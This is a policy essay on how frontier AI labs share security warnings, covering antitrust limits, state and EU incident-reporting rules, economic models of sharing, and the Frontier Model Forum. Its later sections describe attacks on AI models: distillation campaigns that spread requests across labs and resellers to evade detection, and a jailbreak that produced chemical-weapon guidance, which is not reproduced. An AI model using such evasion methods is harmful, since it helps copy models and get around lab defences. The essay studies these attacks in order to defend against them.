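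On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down AI development, which they say would make subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown on 12 September and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for an exemption.

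Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said companies need not wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would support an exemption. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

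In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether competing firms need special protection if they agree to slow or coordinate new capabilities for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Evan Miller, a lawyer, argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

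Neither the lawsuit nor the experts' answers settle whether labs may share security information. Both concern agreements to limit what companies develop or sell, and a lab that tells its rivals about a stolen password does not limit anyone's output. A court could rule against the companies without casting doubt on the legality of such warnings, or dismiss the case without deciding whether the 2015 act covers data poisoning.

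The lawsuit still matters to a lab's lawyers because private plaintiffs filed it only six days after the public statements. Agency guidance would not have prevented that. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and were still working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). New guidelines could easily confirm that the 2014 statement applies to attacks on AI models. This would reassure labs about lawsuits from the government, but only legislation could protect them from other plaintiffs.

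### Duties in California and New York

Antitrust law does not prevent a lab from obeying a legal duty to disclose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes such duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework has to describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company could comply while admitting that it can't stop an attack by a nation-state.

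Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not trigger this duty.

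New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 defined an incident more broadly, including the theft of weights if the theft gave clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, even if no harm had yet occurred. Before signing, Hochul agreed with legislators on changes that brought the act closer to SB 53, and these appear to have narrowed the definition. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

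### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models adequately against cyberattacks and to report serious incidents. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

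The Code requires more of labs than the state laws do. A signatory must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, and these must include at least insiders and non-state outsiders. That minimum is roughly RAND's SL3. The Code lists measures for protecting unreleased weights, among them encryption, background checks, limits on output from interfaces that can reach the weights, and confidential computing where appropriate. A signatory may use other measures if it can show that they achieve the same objectives.

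The Code requires a lab to send a first report within five days when it has a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The requirement applies even if no one is hurt, so it would cover thefts that SB 53 leaves out, as long as the lab noticed the theft and the Code applied to the stolen model. The Code may not apply to a model that a lab uses only internally.

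| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New York State | AI Office |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Is theft of weights enough by itself? | No | Apparently not | Yes, if it is a serious breach |
| What the public sees | The framework, with redactions | The framework, with redactions | A summary where needed, with sensitive parts removed |

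None of these rules requires a lab to warn its competitors. California exempts incident reports from public records requests and plans to publish only anonymous yearly summaries. A lab that discovered a break-in could legally take days to tell a government, which might then tell nobody else. Labs would still need a closed body for warning each other, or a government willing to pass warnings on quickly.

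### What labs may leave out

SB 53 allows a company to redact its published framework to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of material it has removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The EU Code lets signatories leave out details that would weaken their defences or reveal sensitive commercial information.

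A lab can therefore comply while withholding the details most useful to a thief. It might publish that it limits outgoing data and requires two people to approve a copy of the weights, but redact the exact limit, the name of the device that enforces it and the list of staff who can approve exceptions. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which contains redacted caveats, shows what such a disclosure might look like.

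The same freedom could let a company hide weak security. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not require companies to send the state an unredacted framework, so officials might not know there is anything to investigate. The EU Code gives the AI Office access to the full documents, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The AI Office can then compare a lab's public claims with its private account, but it must also protect those documents from the spies who target the labs.

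## Whether closed sharing bodies work

No law makes labs warn one another, so warnings depend on closed bodies and on what their members choose to contribute. Members also have to keep one another's secrets, and people outside these bodies may need protection from dangers that only the members know about. More than 20 years ago, when the US government was encouraging industries to set up information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), economists were asking whether members would contribute.

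### Why members hold back

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that would each lose an amount L in a breach. A firm can make a breach less likely by spending money, x, on security. It also benefits from the other firm's spending, y, to the extent that the other firm shares what it has learned. If the other firm shares a fraction θ, the firm chooses x to minimise its expected loss plus its spending:

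P(x, θy) × L + x,

where P is the probability of a breach. The model leaves out the most obvious reasons for secrecy. Nothing leaks, sharing has no direct cost, and neither firm gains customers when the other suffers a breach.

If somebody could compel both firms to share, both would benefit, because each could reach the same level of security for less money. Their security would not necessarily improve, though. In one numerical example, a firm that receives the other's information cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 units, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because it saves more than the extra risk costs it. If the firm were a frontier lab, the public might be worse off, since much of the harm from stolen weights would fall on people outside the lab.

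When two firms can each choose how much to share, Gordon and colleagues find that neither shares anything. The simplest version of their model shows why. Suppose each of two labs would spend $10 million on security on its own, and a lab that shares passes on half the value of its spending to the other. Each lab spends just enough to reach the security that $10 million would buy. Lab A's spending therefore depends on whether it shares and whether Lab B does.

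| | Lab B shares | Lab B does not share |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A shares | $6.7 million | $10 million |
| Lab A does not share | $5 million | $10 million |

If B shares, A saves $1.7 million by withholding its own information, because B then has to spend the full $10 million and A benefits from half of that larger effort. B has the same incentive, so both labs may end up paying $10 million when they could have paid $6.7 million each.

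This result depends on the assumption that a firm spends less on security when it receives help. That is plausible if the help is a free tool, but a lab that hears about an intruder at a rival might be alarmed and spend more. The model also covers only a single round between two firms. In a small body whose members deal with one another for years, the others can stop sharing with a member that never contributes, though they may struggle to tell whether a quiet member is holding back or has nothing to report.

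Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, added rivalry and leaks. In their model, two competing firms decide how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set their prices. A firm can lose customers if the information it shares leaks, but customers also trust a firm more when its competitor is helping it prevent breaches. The firms end up sharing some information but never all of it.

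That outcome follows almost directly from Gal-Or and Ghose's assumptions that the first bit of sharing brings more benefit than risk and that the last bit brings more risk than benefit. Without the extra trust from customers, the firms would share nothing.

Other results are less obvious. When one firm shares or invests more, the other does too, whereas Gordon and colleagues predict free-riding. Firms also share more if they are large and if their products are close substitutes. One reason is that sharing makes the rival's product more attractive, so the rival can raise its price and the firm can then raise its own. Competition authorities might be concerned about these price increases.

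Frontier labs are large and sell similar products, so this model predicts more sharing among them than in most industries. But the prediction depends on customers valuing the cooperation. A bank or a government department might, though few people probably choose a chatbot because its maker reports intrusions to competitors. In both models, firms voluntarily share less than would be best for society.

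To close the gap, Gordon and colleagues suggest that the sharing body charge each member for the losses that other members suffered from breaches, and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected if everyone shared fully. A member that withheld a useful warning would then pay for the consequences. To calculate these amounts, the body would need to know how likely each member is to suffer a breach and how much it would lose. But nobody can put a reliable price on stolen weights, and a lab may not notice the theft. A subsidy for each report would be simpler, but members could collect it by sending reports of little value.

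### The record of older bodies

Early evidence seemed to support the pessimists. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which fewer than 10% of respondents said their company notified an ISAC after a security incident, while about 48% said it told no one. Some of these companies may not have had an ISAC to notify, so the survey does not measure how willing members were to contribute. Gordon and colleagues described the available data as largely anecdotal.

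The financial sector's centre, FS-ISAC, is a natural comparison for labs because banks are also rivals facing the same thieves. But it is a private body, and there seem to be no public official figures on how much its members contribute. Government auditors examine the government's part in sharing, as the Treasury's inspector general did for that department (Treasury OIG, 2024). Treasury staff collect intelligence about threats to banks, rewrite it in unclassified form, and pass it to the industry, according to IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). This is useful to banks, but it doesn't show that they tell one another about their own failures.

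The best official figures are for Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that CISA has run since 2016. Government agencies, companies, ISACs and foreign partners use it to exchange threat indicators, such as an attacker's network address, in a form that computers can read and act on. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG), gives the number of participants and the volume of indicators and defensive measures they shared.

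| Year | Participants | Items shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The 2022 collapse came mainly from one federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million items and then stopped. It had unspecified security concerns about transferring information from its own system to AIS, according to The Washington Times (2024). The 2024 recovery also came mainly from one participant, a cybersecurity platform that joined that March. It added more than 4 million items to each of two collections, which was 89% of the collection open to all participants and 83% of the collection for federal agencies. Without it, the 2024 total would have been less than 2.3 million.

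The number of participants fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The Record reported that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supply data. Quality was a problem even while the programme was growing. DHS OIG (2020) recommended hiring more staff and getting participants to share more, but DHS OIG (2022) still found limited progress in improving the information's quality.

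Participants may still find the service worthwhile. For the 2025 audit, the inspector general asked 135 of them for their views. The ten that replied, all private organisations, called AIS useful, but participants that had lost interest were probably less likely to reply. CISA puts the average running cost at $1 million a month, or about $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. IC OIG concluded that threat information sharing among the agencies covered by the 2015 act had improved in 2023 and 2024, but that the Treasury and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not use AIS to receive it.

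Free-riding explains part of this record. Most participants could receive indicators without supplying many, and did, even though an attacker's address is among the least embarrassing things a company can share. The Frontier Model Forum has only six members, so each can more easily see whether the others contribute. But a small body also depends more on each large contributor. If Google or Anthropic stopped sharing, the others might lose much of what they receive.

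### Leaks from a trusted centre

Few leaks from sharing bodies have become public. Gal-Or and Ghose describe two from early 2003, both involving CERT, which collected reports of software flaws. In January the security company Next Generation Software Services claimed that CERT had passed the company's confidential reports to third parties, including potential competitors. The company cut its ties with CERT. By March a hacker had intercepted documents from CERT and posted details of a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list.

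These failures need different remedies. Clear rules about who may receive a report, such as the Traffic Light Protocol's labels, could prevent a dispute like the one in January, but they would not stop someone from stealing the report. Protecting against theft requires better security at the centre or fewer details in its files.

A lab can't use two old cases to estimate how likely a leak is today, because nobody has published how many confidential reports such centres handled safely. No leak from the Frontier Model Forum's channel has become public, but its agreement is less than two years old, and a spy reading its reports would keep that secret. The federal agency's withdrawal from AIS shows that concern about security can damage a sharing body without any known leak.

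### What the Frontier Model Forum has shown

In November 2025, eight months after the Forum announced its agreement, *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* described the available details on how members were implementing and using it as "unclear". The paper is by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies' safety practices.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reported that members had "successfully shared" all three kinds of information in the agreement: vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It mentioned collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols", so members may be exchanging some defences as well as problems. Members had also used the channel to develop test data and draft guidance on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes.

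These examples are mostly about preventing misuse of a model through its normal service. None is clearly about protecting weights, although a report of attempted unauthorised access could be. The update included no figures, and neither did the slides that the Frontier Model Forum presented at a US government workshop in May. As of September, the Forum's list of publications included no later progress report.

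Outsiders can therefore check who belongs to the Forum and what the agreement covers, but not whether it works. The Forum could publish how many warnings members sent, how many members sent at least one, how long the warnings took to arrive and how often a recipient fixed something as a result. A thief would learn almost nothing from these yearly totals. Without them, it is also unfair to compare the Forum with older bodies, since the public knows about the weaknesses of AIS only because auditors published them.

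Chris Meserole, who heads the Forum, told a House subcommittee in June that channels for sharing information on frontier risks should focus on "signal rather than volume", and that governments should strengthen existing channels before creating new ones (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The AIS figures support the first point, because 10 million items a year can come largely from one automated source. But a body that promises few, valuable reports has even more reason to show that somebody used them.

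xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, is still outside the Forum, as are Mistral and the leading Chinese developers. A thief who wants a frontier model can pick a lab that does not receive the members' warnings. In February the Forum announced that it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies, but it does not appear to have announced that any has taken part.

### Distillation as a test

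The clearest known use of the Forum's channel concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published material on it, and the Forum issued a brief. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms of service.

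Pooling evidence ought to help labs detect distillation. Suppose a company uses one group of servers to send 100,000 requests, split equally among four labs, and each lab investigates any group that sends it more than 40,000. Each lab would see only 25,000 requests and wouldn't investigate, but it would if it could see the total. Attackers do split up their requests in this way, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI.

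The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of obtaining billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. It says the Chinese government was probably aware of this. The firms allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They also used resellers that hide who is sending the requests, including a grey market of go-betweens known as "transfer stations". If a lab blocked one route, software automatically switched to another.

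It is hard to say what the labs' cooperation achieved, because nobody has published how many accounts they closed because of a rival's tip. According to the agencies, Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. The UK AI Security Institute published its evaluation of that model's hacking abilities on 30 April, so much of the copying probably happened after the labs had started to pool evidence. Their cooperation may have reduced the copying, but it evidently did not stop it.

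The agencies linked six firms to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which no single lab could have done from its own records. They might have used evidence the labs had pooled, separate reports from each lab or their own intelligence, so the advisory does not prove that the Forum's exchange worked. In September they were still urging companies to combine evidence from model developers, cloud platforms and resellers. This suggests the existing cooperation was too narrow, at least for campaigns that deliberately spread their requests across all three.

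Anyone can read the advisory, including xAI, small developers outside the Forum, and the firms it accuses. It recommends that labs subtly alter answers when they suspect distillation, so that the copied data is less useful. The agencies also report that the firms already had sophisticated ways to check answer quality and detect such countermeasures. The firms therefore probably learned little from the general idea, but a description of how one lab alters its answers could have helped them filter out the changes.

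Labs have several reasons to be more open about distillers than about their own weaknesses. A list of suspicious accounts shows what an outsider did and need not reveal how a lab protects its weights. Cheap copies compete with every lab, so a tip to a rival also protects the sender's business. Blaming a foreign competitor may win a lab sympathy from the government, while admitting a mistake risks lawsuits, embarrassed customers and closer regulation. A lab that receives a list of accounts can also use it immediately by searching its own records.

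Even in this favourable case, the legal limits were unclear. In the June testimony, Meserole asked for clear guidance on which security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. Sharing would be harder after a theft of weights, because the most useful warning would explain how the thief got in, and the lab would have to describe its own failure. It could still send its rivals the attacker's addresses and tools within hours, and hold back the rest until it had repaired the flaw.

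### Flaws that stay with one lab

Confidentiality can also stop a warning before it reaches a sharing body. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, discuss independent researchers who find a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, but researchers must first sign a confidentiality agreement. Under Anthropic's terms, they need its "express consent" to disclose even flaws it has already fixed. OpenAI's terms cover all findings and communications.

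According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it is legally unclear whether a researcher who has signed may tell the other companies. The company that received the report could pass it on through the Frontier Model Forum, but outsiders cannot find out whether it did. A non-member such as xAI would not receive it through the agreement.

A researcher who hasn't signed may have nobody to report a problem to. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a jailbreak that produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from responding, because written evidence that they knew of a danger could later help someone prove negligence. The same fear could make a lab reluctant to write down a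 weakness in its weight security and send it to five competitors.

Companies have a good reason to ask for silence at first, since criminals could use a jailbreak before it is fixed. This justifies a delay, but not permanent secrecy or a ban on telling other affected companies. Anthropic already uses looser terms for jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model that enable cyberattacks. Anyone can report one without signing an agreement, and may also report it to other companies. Researchers must coordinate the timing with Anthropic before publishing.

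Jailbreaks do not give anyone a copy of the weights, but similar contract terms could weaken weight security. Suppose a specialist hired to attack a lab's systems finds a flaw in a device that three other labs also use to limit outgoing data. If the contract covers all findings, only the lab that paid can decide whether to warn the manufacturer or the other labs. A clause allowing confidential reports to anyone affected by the same flaw would solve this without revealing how the lab set up its own device.

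Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, warn all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a deadline for publication. The clearinghouse would also publish how often people found serious flaws and how long each company took to fix them, which would supply some of the evidence the Forum has not released. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT's coordination centre, but it will help only if the labs respond.

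A clearinghouse would hold details of unfixed flaws from many companies, and CERT's troubles in 2003 show that such a centre can lose control of that information. Sharing a jailbreak that works on four companies' models may be worth that risk because all four need to fix it, but sharing a flaw in the layout of one lab's weight enclave is not, since no other lab could use the warning.
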